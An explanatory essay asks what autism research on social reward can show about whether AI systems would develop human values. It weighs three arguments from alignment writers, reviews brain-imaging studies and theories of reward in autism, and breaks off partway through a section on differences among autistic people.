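# What autism can and cannot show about the values of artificial minds

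## The arguments from autism to the values of AI

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the ends people intend. Its researchers often look to humans for evidence, because humans are the only general intelligences anyone has watched grow up to care about one another. Some look to autistic people in particular. They reason that autistic people differ from the majority in what their brains find rewarding about other people, and that an AI would differ too, probably by much more. The values autistic people develop might then hint at the values an AI would develop.

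In an invented case, an autistic woman was much less drawn to adults' smiles as a small child than her brother was. She did not seek praise, and she learned to read faces slowly, by deliberate study. At forty she volunteers at a food bank, refuses to lie for her employer and worries about a sick friend. If her brain's early signals about people really did differ from her brother's, and she still came to care about much the same things, then perhaps concern for others does not require exactly the right signals, and an AI with different ones could develop it too. Another observer might point out that she had to work out things her brother picked up without effort, and that a machine would have to work out all of them.

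Empirical research would have to establish how many real lives resemble hers. Working out what her life would imply about machines requires a few concepts from machine learning and neuroscience.

### Reward, values and autism

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what happens, and the system learns to do more of what scores well. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from a reward function that fits on one line: plus one for giving checkmate, minus one for being checkmated, and zero for a draw. Training on that reward produced detailed evaluations of which positions are good and which are bad, none of them written by a programmer. If the sign of the reward were flipped, the same training would produce a program with wildly different preferences. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI alignment in Boston, has used this example in forum debates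 to argue that changing a newborn's innate reward would also produce an adult with wildly different preferences.

Innate reward is what a brain finds good or bad without having learned to. Pain is bad, food is good to a hungry animal, and Byrnes thinks there are dozens of other examples. His 2025 essay *Social drives 1* treats reward as a signal in the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating sets off, not the cheese itself. Social reward is the part that comes from other people, such as from a smile, approval or company.

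Values are what a person, on reflection, cares about and acts for, as distinct from skills, manners and passing pleasures. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, gave a useful test in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Most programmers would not mind a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but they do want to go on being good people. They endorse the wish to be good when they think about it, and other people encourage them to have it.

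Nobody is born wanting world peace, so something has to connect innate reward to values of this kind. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains the connection through what he calls desires. When a reward signal arrives, the brain gives credit to whatever concept was active just before, and that concept then seems good as an end in itself. A desire lasts only while it keeps tracking a real pattern in the reward. If the reward stops coming, the brain unlearns the desire, which is a problem for one of the arguments below.

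Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from differences in social communication together with restricted or repetitive behaviour, interests or sensory responses. "Neurodivergence" is a wider term for any way of thinking or perceiving that differs from what a society treats as typical, and people whose minds fit the typical pattern are called "neurotypical". The phrase "agentic neurodivergence" entered the AI literature in 2025 as a name for AI systems with differing goals, and it has no bearing on autistic people.

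### A part that learns and a part that steers

The arguments from autism make most sense under a picture of the brain that Byrnes has worked out in more detail than anyone else in the alignment field. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains it plainly. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing very little, like an untrained neural network, and builds up a model of the world and plans of action over a lifetime. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its wiring in advance, and it supplies the innate drives, the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. These signals draw young squirrels to acorns and young humans to faces and voices, although the learning machinery of the two species has much the same design.

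This picture does not yet explain how an abstract thought can produce a reward. A scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels shame, which is a negative reward, but the brainstem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors provide the link. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, using whatever patterns in the learning subsystem help. An abstract thought ("she saw my mistake") can then trigger an ancient reaction. On his account, this is also why a person can get a reward merely by thinking. Someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels the pleasure then, even with nobody else in the room.

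Byrnes names the two kinds of social reward that matter most for morality. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure a person feels when friends or people they look up to seem happy, and the displeasure they feel when those people seem to suffer. Approval Reward is the pleasure of seeming to be well regarded by those people, and the displeasure of seeming to be poorly regarded.

He proposes that both come from a single circuit, which also produces their hostile counterparts towards enemies. He thinks several other social drives run on separate circuits, including play, loneliness, love and a general drive to think about and interact with other people. "Social reward" therefore covers several drives, and a person could differ from the majority in only one of them.

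*Asterisk* cites some evidence for the broad division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a complicated set of inborn instructions would need them. The details are much less certain. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the cell groups he proposes for telling friend from enemy.

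He cares about the question because he expects the first truly general AI to be "brain-like AGI", his term for a system that learns as the human brain does, under a reward function that its programmers choose. Those programmers would be writing the system's steering subsystem, so they would need to know which parts of the human one are necessary for decency and which they could leave out or get slightly wrong. At first sight, autistic people look like a natural experiment on this.

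### The robustness argument

The most hopeful reading of the experiment is that human values survive a change in reward. No writer appears to have made this argument in full for autism, though people who discuss alignment will recognise the reasoning. It draws on shard theory, an account of human values that Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022.

Shard theory assumes that the cortex starts out more or less randomly wired, that it learns mostly by predicting what it will experience next, and that a crude, hard-wired reward system strengthens whichever thoughts led up to a reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a social example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system fires and strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many repetitions the person has a "friendship-shard",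 a learned influence that becomes active when the friend is near and pushes towards spending time together. On this theory, values are collections of such shards, and they usually attach to things in the world, in this case the friend, rather than to the reward signal itself.

If crude signals are enough to grow something as elaborate as friendship, then perhaps the exact signals do not matter much. Pope has argued this way from blindness. People blind from birth miss every innate reward that depends on sight, and their visual cortex takes on other work, yet they grow up with human values. He concluded that the formation of values "can't be that sensitive to delicate parameters" of learning or reward. The robustness argument puts autism in the place of blindness:

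1. Autistic people have had altered social reward since early childhood.
2. Autistic people hold human values. They care about other people's welfare, about fairness and about honesty.
3. Human values grow out of reward, through learning, so premises 1 and 2 together show values surviving a change in the reward that produced them.
4. If values survive that change, they will probably survive others, including the change from a human reward function to an AI's.

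*Conclusion:* an AI could come to hold human values even if its designers failed to copy human reward exactly.

Autism is in one way a better test than blindness of whether kindness depends on particular pleasures. Hardly anyone thinks kindness comes from the pleasures of sight, but many think it comes from the pleasures of company and approval. A person who lacked some of those pleasures and was still kind would be strong evidence against that view.

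Shard theory also complicates the argument it supports. It holds that reward shapes values fairly directly, which suggests that different rewards should produce different values. Pope and Turner speculated that adults care about children partly because of an inborn response to smiles and large eyes. A reader asked them whether an adult without that response would then lack the machinery to care about a drowning child. Pope's general view of such cases is that values shift smoothly, so that someone who gets more reward from dogs would like dogs a bit more, not want to fill the universe with them. This is reassuring about small errors in a reward function but much less so about large ones, and the gap between a human and an AI may be very large.

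Byrnes's condition on desires raises a harder problem, this time for premise 3. If a desire fades once reward stops supporting it, then an autistic adult who has cared about other people for forty years must be getting some reward that sustains the caring. Sympathy Reward would be enough. If autism weakens the drive to attend to people but leaves sympathy untouched, premises 1 and 2 are true but the argument still fails, because the particular reward behind the values never changed.

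It may also be that values depend little on innate reward. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and AI, argued in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, and that they are only loosely tied to low-level reward. He warned that much of the essay was speculation and probably wrong in places. If he is right about the main point, an autistic child would acquire human values the way she acquires English. The conclusion about AI might still hold for a system that learns from human writing, but it would hold because of the writing.

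### The missing-instincts argument

The second argument began as a reply to an optimistic post, *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, which the writer Kaj Sotala published on the forum LessWrong in early 2023. The post proposes that people have an innate motive to see those they care about get what they want, and that this motive works by simulation. When a friend who collects dolls finds a new one, Sotala's mental model of her predicts delight, and the prediction is itself pleasant. People constantly run such simulations for ordinary purposes. When two people pick up a table, for instance, each knows without a word which end to take. On this hypothesis, a social creature that can already simulate others needs only to find their simulated satisfaction pleasant in order to be kind, so an AI that could model people well enough to follow their instructions would already have most of what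 kindness requires.

Sotala anticipated the objection that humans may simulate one another easily because their brains are alike, whereas an AI's would be different from ours. Sotala replied in part by pointing to autistic people, suggesting that some of them make up for a lack of "hardware-accelerated" social intuition by building explicit models of what drives others, until they understand people better than those who never had to try.

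A reader drew the opposite lesson. An AI without the relevant evolutionary history, this reader wrote, "will be in an exaggerated version of the autistic person's position". It would need an explicit model of people from the start. And if it were cleverer than the humans around it, the reader could see no reason for it to bother with simulation, which suits humans because of the particular hardware they have. In full, the argument looks like this:

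1. Most people understand others through fast, innate machinery for simulating them, and the same machinery helps to make other people's happiness matter to them.
2. Autistic people have less of this machinery and lean more on explicit models.
3. An AI would have none of it, and would depend on explicit models altogether.
4. An explicit model of what people want gives its owner no push towards wanting it for them.

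*Conclusion:* an AI would, by default, relate to people less well than human beings relate to one another.

The forum remark covers the second and third premises. The first comes from Sotala's hypothesis, and the conclusion does not follow without the fourth.

Sotala replied that AI systems had recently become good at several things once thought to require human intuition, such as Go, language and art, and that intuitive social modelling might well be next. This was a fair answer about understanding people, and the progress of language models since then has strengthened it. But "relating well" to people can also mean caring about them, which the reply doesn't address. Byrnes pressed this point in the same discussion. He pointed out that an advanced AI will certainly have a clear concept of "not killing everyone", and that one could also say designers need only add a small component to make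 the AI value it, but how to build that component is an unsolved problem.

The premises about autistic people have the same ambiguity. Reading faces slowly or with effort is a difference in understanding, and it doesn't imply that the person cares less. Sotala's own example describes people who came to understand others unusually well. The argument would need evidence that autistic people care less about others to support a gloomy conclusion about an AI's values, and neither Sotala nor the reader claimed that they do. Even the difference in understanding is disputed. Byrnes rejects the idea that autistic people have less social intelligence, arguing that autistic and neurotypical people each have to work harder to predict the other.

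### The competence argument

Byrnes made the third argument, which is not about what autistic people value, in a 2022 forum exchange with a writer who thought that human values are not very special. The writer thought that any practical learning machine would need curiosity and a drive to gain influence over its surroundings, and that much of human motivation, including status-seeking, follows from those two. Byrnes disagreed. He said that people have pride, guilt, affection, an innate sense of fairness and an appetite for revenge because these helped their ancestors thrive in small bands of hunter-gatherers, whereas a machine for inventing better solar cells needs none of them.

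As a further piece of evidence he compared neurotypical people, autistic people and "sociopaths", an everyday word for people whom researchers would mostly describe in terms of psychopathy, a pattern of callousness and weak guilt. Their social drives show "huge variation", he wrote, yet "people in all three categories can be smart and competent". The reasoning has few steps:

1. Neurotypical people, autistic people and people with psychopathy differ greatly in the strength of their various social drives.
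2. Some people in each group are highly capable.
3. So high capability does not require the typical human set of social drives.

*Conclusion:* an AI could be highly capable without human social drives, and making it more capable will not by itself supply them.

Byrnes's comparison does not imply that autism and psychopathy are alike. It requires only that each group's drives depart from the typical pattern, and they can do so in quite different ways.

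This argument needs the least evidence of the three. Premise 2 is an existence claim, so a handful of capable people in each group would establish it. The argument is weakest in the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. Everyone in the comparison has some social drives and was brought up among people who have them, so the comparison shows that people can be competent with differing social drives, but not that they would be competent without any.

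Byrnes's opponent conceded the main point, that a capable agent could do without the circuits for anger and empathy, and expected AI developers to include empathy on purpose. Byrnes doubted that they would know how, and feared that some would leave it out just to see what happened. He also described how ordinary commerce could produce a system with very unhuman drives. A developer who wants to get rich might reward an AI for satisfying its curiosity and for every rise in the developer's bank balance. No human has ever been born with the second drive, but such a system might be very capable.

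### Opposite hopes from the same people

The robustness argument and the missing-instincts argument start from nearly the same observation, that autistic people's innate social equipment differs from the majority's. They draw on different results, so one gives reason for hope about AI and the other for alarm. According to the robustness argument, this difference changes little about what autistic people care about, so a machine's values should change little too. According to the missing-instincts argument, autistic people have some difficulty dealing with a mostly neurotypical world, so a machine should have far more. Both observations could be correct. An AI might then share human concerns but act on them clumsily, or it might share none of them, since both arguments extrapolate well beyond the human evidence.

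Each of the three arguments has to pass a series of checks before it can support any conclusion about AI, and the checks are harder for some of the arguments to pass than for others.

| Check | Robustness argument | Missing-instincts argument | Competence argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does social reward differ in autism? | It must, from early life, and in the rewards that produce values | It must, or the intuitive modelling of people must | Some social drive must differ in strength |
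| Whom do the studies describe? | The same people must have both the altered reward and the human values | The difficulty must be general among autistic people | A few capable people are enough |
| What do autistic people value? | Much the same things as others, in substance | They must lose something beyond typical manners | No requirement |
| What do they say about their own motives? | Their concern must be their own and not an imitation for the sake of fitting in | Their accounts must bear out the lack of intuition | No requirement |
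| Could something other than innate reward explain the result? | Culture, teaching and intact drives must not be doing the work, unless an AI would have them too | The trouble must come from missing instincts and not from mutual misunderstanding | Capability must not depend on other human drives that an AI would lack |
| Does the result extend to minds built and trained in other ways? | Values must survive a far larger change in reward | The difficulty must grow as the instincts shrink to nothing | Capability must survive the loss of social drives altogether |

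A failed check would weaken some of these arguments more than others. If many autistic people turned out to have ordinary social reward, the robustness argument would lose its first premise and all its force. The missing-instincts argument could still rest on differences in how people model one another. The competence argument would hardly be affected, because the people with psychopathy in Byrnes's comparison could support it on their own.

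## Does autism change what people find socially rewarding?

The robustness argument assumes that autistic people have responded differently to social rewards since early childhood. A prominent theory in autism research implies this, and researchers have tested the theory for well over a decade, often by scanning people's brains while they play games to win coins or see smiling faces. They have found a small difference in how autistic people's brains respond to rewards, but it may have little to do with social rewards in particular.

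### The social motivation theory

Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*, gave the theory its best-known statement. By social motivation they mean three tendencies that most people have from infancy: to notice people before other things, to seek and enjoy their company, and to work at keeping their good opinion. They argue that all three are weaker in autism, and that this weakness comes first in a chain of causes:

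1. A baby finds faces, voices and company less rewarding than other babies do.
2. The baby therefore looks at people less and listens to them less.
3. Over the years the child gets less practice with people and misses much of what other children learn from them.
4. The older child is then less skilled socially, for instance at working out what someone else is thinking.

An older account, often called "mindblindness", reverses the order. On this view, autistic children first have trouble understanding other people's thoughts, then lose interest in company because it is so hard to follow. The order matters for the robustness argument because, if the older account is right, the baby's innate reward may have been ordinary, and the child learned any later indifference to company.

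Chevallier and colleagues predicted that weak social motivation would appear before any trouble understanding other minds, and in nearly all autistic people, whereas trouble understanding other minds might affect only some. They had evidence for parts of this. Many autistic people pass the standard tests of understanding what others believe, and infants who later receive a diagnosis already look at people in unusual ways at six months. But nobody had given autistic infants a suitable test of understanding other minds, so the researchers could not show which difference came first.

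Other evidence concerns reputation. In one experiment, autistic children judged the quality of a drawing the experimenter had made, and the experimenter's presence hardly affected their ratings. In another, autistic adults gave no more to charity when someone was watching than when alone. Weaker Approval Reward, to use Byrnes's term, would produce both results, but so would an ordinary wish for approval in someone who doesn't stop to think about what the onlooker expects.

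The theory is also narrower than its name suggests. Chevallier and colleagues hold that attachment to parents and the desire for love and sex are intact in autism. They argue that bonds with kin and mates are ancient, whereas the drive to join in with unrelated partners evolved separately, among people who depended on sharing food. So even if the theory is entirely correct, an autistic child still finds it rewarding to be close to a parent, and if that child later cares about other people, the caring did not develop without social reward.

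The first link in the chain is the hardest to test, because infants cannot report what they enjoy. The review *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* reports that infants later diagnosed with autism paid less attention to faces, made less eye contact, showed fewer signs of pleasure during social play and responded more weakly to their own names. *Reward processing differences in autism* (Unruh and Mosconi, 2026) adds that by 12 months autistic toddlers turn towards faces and voices less than toddlers with other developmental delays do. These findings are good evidence that attention differs early but weaker evidence that reward does, since a child may look away from a face because it gives little pleasure, because it is unpleasant, or because listening is easier without looking.

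Chevallier and colleagues acknowledged the gap and asked for direct measures of social motivation. One such measure is effort, and in an experiment mentioned in the review *From early markers to neuro-developmental mechanisms of autism*, autistic children worked as hard as other children at a computer task to see faces. Researchers have also tried to raise social reward with oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Chevallier and colleagues thought it promising, but according to *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research*, several later studies found that it had no effect or a negative one. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because oxytocin may be a poor way of making company more rewarding.

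### How researchers measure reward

Most of the direct evidence comes from older children and adults, and much of it from a game called the incentive delay task. The largest study to use it is by Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues (2023), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders*. Each round of their version went as follows:

1. An arrow appeared on a screen. An upward arrow meant that the player could win something in this round, and a horizontal arrow meant that there was nothing to win.
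2. The screen flashed, and the player pressed a button as quickly as possible.
3. A player who had been fast enough in a winning round saw the reward, which was a two-euro or two-pound coin in one version of the game and a woman's smiling face in the other. In all other cases the player saw a blurred picture.

Each version took five minutes and had 15 winning rounds and 15 neutral ones. A scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. The researchers subtracted the brain's response to the horizontal arrow from its response to the upward one to get a score for anticipating a reward. They did the same with the pictures to get a score for receiving one. Psychologists often call these two phases "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and "liking", the pleasure of having it.

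The scores are weaker evidence about pleasure than these names suggest. Researchers look mainly at the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that usually becomes more active when a reward is coming. Its activity also reflects learning, prediction and the weighing of one reward against another, and Baumeister and colleagues warn that the task cannot separate these. Each score is also a difference between two responses, so a low score could come from a weak response to the winning arrow or a strong response to the neutral arrow.

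The task is also hard to use as evidence about reward functions, because players have to learn that an upward arrow means a coin. A weaker response to the arrow could mean that they find the coin less rewarding or that they have learned the link less firmly. The striatum is part of Byrnes's learning subsystem, not the steering subsystem that supplies innate reward, so the task measures an effect of innate reward after many years of learning. The response to receiving a smile should be closer to innate reward than the response to an arrow, although people also learn associations with smiles over a lifetime.

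### What the studies found

The early studies were small, and some of them supported the theory. In *Social and monetary reward processing in autism spectrum disorders* (2012), Delmonte, Balsters and colleagues scanned 21 autistic teenagers and young men and 21 others of similar age and IQ. The groups did not differ while anticipating a reward. When the reward arrived, the autistic group had a weaker response than the other group in the neighbouring dorsal striatum to smiles, but not to coins.

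*Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism* (Lin, Rangel and Adolphs, 2012) describes an experiment that used no brain scans. Ten autistic adults and a comparison group of ten chose repeatedly between cartoon slot machines and had to learn by trial and error which was best. In one version the machines paid out or took away a dollar, and in the other they produced a happy, neutral or angry face with a matching voice. With faces as the reward, the autistic group picked the best machine 85% of the time and the comparison group 96%. With money, the autistic group did slightly better than the comparison group. The two groups rated the happy faces almost equally pleasant, with average scores of 2.25 and 2.33. The autistic players seem to have liked the smiles as much as the others did but learned less from them. With ten people in each group, one or two unusual players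 could have produced much of this result.

Other small studies contradicted these. Some found weaker responses to money, some found weaker responses to smiles in a different phase of the game, and some found no difference. *Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (Clements, Zoltowski et al., 2018) pooled 13 scanning studies with 259 autistic people and 246 others. It reports the gap between the groups as *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread among individuals. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. In parts of the reward system, the autistic group responded less both to social rewards (*d* = −0.25) and to non-social ones such as money (*d* = −0.22).

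When the team separated anticipation from receipt, they found that autistic people responded less than others while anticipating social rewards but more on receiving them. The reverse held for non-social rewards. Only three of the studies allowed this comparison for social rewards, so the pattern needed a proper test.

Baumeister and colleagues scanned 212 autistic people and 181 others, aged 7 to 30, at centres across Europe. They expected to find the same reversal but did not. The autistic group had a weaker response in the ventral striatum while anticipating a reward (*d* = −0.39 on the left side and −0.44 on the right), and the gap did not differ significantly between smiles and coins. On receiving a reward, the autistic group had a slightly stronger response (*d* = 0.23), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two groups were equally fast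 and accurate in the game.

A difference of 0.44 is modest. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about a third of the autistic participants responded more strongly than the average person in the comparison group. That is hard to reconcile with the prediction that nearly all autistic people have weak social motivation, at least if this task measures it. Participants with more marked autistic traits did not respond more weakly, although we would expect them to if weak reward caused the traits. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that their results do not support theories that trace autistic social differences to social reward specifically.

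The researchers list several weaknesses in their study. The smile was a still photograph, everyone played for smiles before playing for coins, and the pictures followed the button press so closely that movement may have affected the scores for receipt. The last weakness matters most here because receipt is the phase closest to innate reward, and the researchers could have missed a real difference in liking.

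A Berlin team found a result in the opposite direction in *Reward responsiveness in autism and autistic traits* (Matyjek, Bayer and Dziobek, 2023). They thought a stranger's photograph was a poor social reward, so they used the face of the experimenter, who had chatted with each participant for about twenty minutes beforehand. They preregistered their hypotheses and recorded electrical activity at the scalp, pupil size and reaction times. The 26 autistic participants had larger brain responses early in anticipation and larger pupil responses to the feedback than 26 people with few autistic traits, and they reacted just as fast. There was strong statistical evidence that the type of reward did not affect how the two groups compared.

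An earlier study by the same team, *Autistic Traits Affect Reward Anticipation but not Reception* (2020), found that among 51 people without an autism diagnosis, those with more autistic traits had stronger early anticipation of rewards.

The autistic participants in the 2023 study had larger brain responses but rated the rewards as less motivating and less pleasant than the others did, so the larger responses do not show that autistic people enjoy rewards more. Matyjek and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants' brains had to do more work to reach the same performance. They add that a weak response is just as ambiguous, since it may mean a weak reward or an efficient brain. The larger responses also occurred in rounds with nothing to win, so they may reflect alertness or effort rather than reward. This may explain part of the conflict with the European study, which subtracted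 the response to neutral rounds and so would not detect a brain that reacts strongly to every cue.

Reviewers have not settled the matter. The narrative review *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism* reports that just over half of the studies support reduced social reward. Unruh and Mosconi call the scanning results largely inconsistent but still think they point towards weaker responses to social stimuli. In support, they cite the European study's finding of weaker anticipation of social reward, but they leave out that it also found weaker anticipation of money. This omission makes the study look like better evidence for the social motivation theory than it is.

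### Social reward, all reward, or personal interests

If autism weakened every reward equally, the robustness argument would be much less interesting, because a uniform reduction is a weak test of whether values are robust. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour earns the most reward. A person whose rewards were all a fifth weaker would still rank a friend's company, a good meal and a pay rise in the same order. The size of a reward does matter somewhat in a real brain, because people may learn more slowly from weak rewards and may not find them worth the effort.

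The European results fit a reduced response to rewards in general better than a specifically social reduction, but they don't prove it. The difference Baumeister and colleagues measured between smiles and coins was smaller than their sample could reliably detect, so they could have missed a small additional effect on social reward. The money condition is also hard to interpret. Unruh and Mosconi point out that money may mean less to people who have had little chance to earn and spend their own, so a weak response to coins could reflect their circumstances rather than their innate response to reward.

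Some rewards produce stronger responses in autistic people, so a uniform reduction cannot be the whole explanation. Many autistic people have intense interests, such as trains or a particular television series. When Clements and colleagues pooled the studies that used such interests as rewards, the autistic group responded more strongly than the comparison group (*d* = 0.42), though the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.07 and 0.78. Benjamin Yerys, a child psychologist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, led a study in which children watched short films in the scanner. According to The Transmitter's *Reward system differences may underlie multiple autism features*, autistic children had much stronger reward responses to films about a favourite topic than to films of social scenes, while other children responded about equally to both.

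Yerys suggests that these interests may gradually crowd out time with other people. If so, an autistic girl might enjoy playing with another child as much as her brother does, but still spend the afternoon with her train timetables because she enjoys them far more. She would appear to have little social motivation, even though she found company no less rewarding. Nobody is born with a taste for timetables, so the extra reward she gets from them must be at least partly learned.

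One study suggests a specifically social difference, and Unruh and Mosconi consider it perhaps the strongest evidence for one. The researchers showed participants pictures of familiar faces and of objects they had chosen as favourites. A region at the front of the brain that helps to represent how much something is worth responded less to the faces in autistic participants than in others, but about equally to the objects in both groups. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion from Berlin that a familiar face makes the difference disappear. However, looking at a picture is different from playing to earn a smile, and the two teams measured different brain signals.

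### The intense world theory

All of these accounts assume that if social reward differs in autism, it is too weak. Kamila and Henry Markram propose nearly the reverse in *The intense world theory* (2010). They argue that small local circuits in the autistic brain react too strongly and learn too readily, especially in the neocortex and in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other strong emotions. In their account, the autistic person perceives, attends, remembers and feels too much, finds the world "painfully intense", and retreats into a limited but safe one.

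Over-reactive circuits would explain social withdrawal without any lack of social reward. The review *The impact of atypical sensory processing on social impairments in autism* sets out the reasoning. Faces and conversation are emotional and unpredictable, so someone with such circuits will avoid them and turn to steady, predictable things. Much as in the social motivation theory, the child then looks away, gets less practice with people and becomes less skilled with them. The two theories propose opposite causes but predict much the same development in childhood.

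The Markrams based their theory on rats exposed before birth to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug. These rats grow up less sociable and more repetitive in their behaviour, and researchers use them as a model of autism. The Markrams and their colleagues found that the rats' amygdala and part of their frontal cortex were over-reactive and unusually quick to change with experience. Remington and Frith (2014), in *Intense world theory raises intense worries*, object that two experimental studies are a narrow base for a theory of all human autism. Some autistic people find ordinary sounds or light overpowering, but others barely notice pain or seek out strong sensations, and a unifying theory has to explain them all. Remington and Frith add that scientists do not agree on whether more neural activity improves processing or impairs it.

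Remington and Frith were most concerned about the treatment the Markrams had recommended in the popular press, a "filtered environment" for young autistic children, without television, bright colours or surprises. They argued that this could do real harm if the theory is wrong, since studies of Romanian orphans show how badly children develop when they get too little stimulation.

Brain scans of humans give the theory partial support. *Structural Covariance of Sensory Networks, the Cerebellum, and Amygdala in Autism* cites recent work in which mildly unpleasant sensations provoked stronger amygdala responses in autistic people, especially those who were more sensitive in daily life. But the theory also predicts strong responses to faces, and the review *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism* reports that the amygdala responds much less to faces in autism. A defender could answer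 that people who find eyes overwhelming look away from them and so take in less of the face, but this explanation is harder to believe because it is so convenient for the theory.

A milder version is better supported. It holds that some autistic people find company difficult because of the noise, touch and unpredictability that come with it. Unruh and Mosconi describe an experiment that replaced pictures with touch from another person and, for comparison, flavoured drinks. The autistic participants responded more strongly than the others in brain regions that process sensation, while their reward circuits showed no notable difference. The reviewers say this raises the question of whether the *social* part of social situations is what puts people off. Many autistic people also report being lonely, which would be surprising if they did not want company.

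### Why the two theories imply different lessons

A missing reward and an overwhelming signal are different changes to a reward function, but they can produce the same behaviour. The table gives invented reward values for three people whom a friend has invited to dinner in a crowded restaurant. The friend also writes letters, which convey warmth without the noise.

| | Typical reward | Weaker social reward | Overwhelming signals |
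|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of the friend | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| Strain of noise and crowding | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| **Dinner in the restaurant** | **+4** | **0** | **−2** |
| **A letter from the friend** | **+5** | **+1** | **+5** |

Neither the second person nor the third has any reason to go to the dinner, and a psychologist who counted their evenings out would find them equally unsociable. But the letter means little to the second person, while it means as much to the third as it would to anyone.

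Suppose that both of them are kind. The second person's kindness is real evidence for the robustness argument, because it developed even though other people's warmth was only a fifth as rewarding as usual. The third person's kindness is weak evidence, because the reward that might have produced it was still at full strength, with a penalty added. An AI developer could conclude from the third person that values survive an added penalty, but not that they survive the loss of the reward.

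The difference is an even bigger problem for the missing-instincts argument, which imagines an AI by exaggerating the autistic person's position. If autistic people get too much from social signals, exaggerating that trait leads further away from a machine that gets nothing from those signals. The competence argument would work with either theory.

### What may be assumed about altered reward

Autistic people's brains probably respond somewhat differently, on average, to the prospect of a reward. The best evidence is the European study, and the pooled results of the smaller studies broadly agree with it. The Berlin results make the direction of the difference less certain than it would be from the European study alone. Autistic and non-autistic people also overlap far too much for anyone to infer from a diagnosis how a person's brain responds to reward.

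The claim that the difference is specific to social reward is much less certain, with perhaps no more than an even chance of being true. The evidence better supports a change in the balance between rewards, with personal interests counting for more. Sensory strain probably also makes company more demanding for some people.

The idea that any of this is innate remains a conjecture. The infants in these studies differ in where they look. The participants who differ in reward are mostly old enough to have had years of awkward or unkind encounters, which could by themselves make a smile less appealing. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to measure reward from infancy, and Unruh and Mosconi report that nobody has yet followed its early components over time in autistic children.

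None of the evidence suggests that social reward is absent in autism. The first premise of the robustness argument can therefore be only that many autistic people probably grow up with a modestly different mix of rewards, in which company may bring less pleasure or more strain than it does for others. If their values turn out to be ordinary human ones, those values will have withstood only a modest change in rewards.

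## Who the studies describe: differences among autistic people

The robustness argument depends on the same people having both altered social reward and human values. Most of the available evidence comes from separate studies, where one team measures reward in a group of autistic people and another team asks a different group to judge moral questions. Combining the averages from these studies is safe only if autistic people are much alike, but they differ in many respects.

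### One diagnosis, many causes

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, because no blood test or brain scan can identify it. Uta Frith, a developmental psychologist who began studying autism in 1966, describes how the diagnosis has widened in *Has Autism Spectrum Disorder Lost its Meaning Leading to Misdiagnosis?* (2026). When she began, researchers saw only children, nearly all with intellectual disabilities. The American diagnostic manual first listed autism in 1980, with language impairment among the criteria. The 1994 edition added Asperger disorder, for people with good language and no intellectual disability. Since 2013 the manual has had a single category, which clinicians can apply at any age and any level of intelligence. A 1966 survey of children in Middlesex found autism in 4 of every 10,000, whereas a recent British study found it in one schoolchild in 57.

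Many different causes can lead to an autism diagnosis. Researchers have linked hundreds of genes to autism. Some autistic people have inherited many common genetic variants, each of which slightly raises the odds. Others carry a rare mutation with a large effect, sometimes a *de novo* one, meaning that neither parent has it. Estimates of how much of the liability to autism comes from common variants range from 12% to 65%, according to *Structural models of genome-wide covariance identify multiple common dimensions in autism*. The paper also reports that autistic people with intellectual disability have more de novo mutations than those without it, and a different pattern of common variants. There is no reason to assume that all these causes affect social reward, or affect it in the same direction.

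### Attempts to divide the spectrum

Two large studies in 2025 looked for patterns in these differences. Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, used data on 5,392 autistic American children aged 4 to 18. Parents' answers to questionnaires about social communication, repetitive behaviour, emotional and behavioural problems, and milestones such as first steps gave 239 features for each child.

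The researchers then fitted a mixture model, which treats the children as belonging to a few hidden classes, each with its own typical pattern of answers. The model estimates those patterns and the probability that each child belongs to each class. They tried up to twelve classes and settled on four.

| Class | Share | Difficulties compared with other autistic children | Genetic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
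| Social/behavioural | 37% | More social and repetitive traits, more anxiety and attention problems, no developmental delay | Common variants linked to ADHD and depression; de novo mutations in genes most active after birth |
| Moderate challenges | 34% | Fewer in every category | Rare mutations in genes that tolerate damage better |
| Mixed, with developmental delay | 19% | Delayed milestones, mixed social and repetitive traits, less anxiety and ADHD | Both de novo and inherited rare mutations, often in genes most active before birth |
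| Broadly affected | 10% | More in every category | The most damaging de novo mutations, in genes active at all stages |

The classes replicated well in a second sample of 861 autistic people assessed by trained clinicians, where the patterns correlated at 0.93 with the original ones. The number of classes is less certain. No single statistic favoured four, and the team chose it partly because clinicians found those classes the easiest to interpret.

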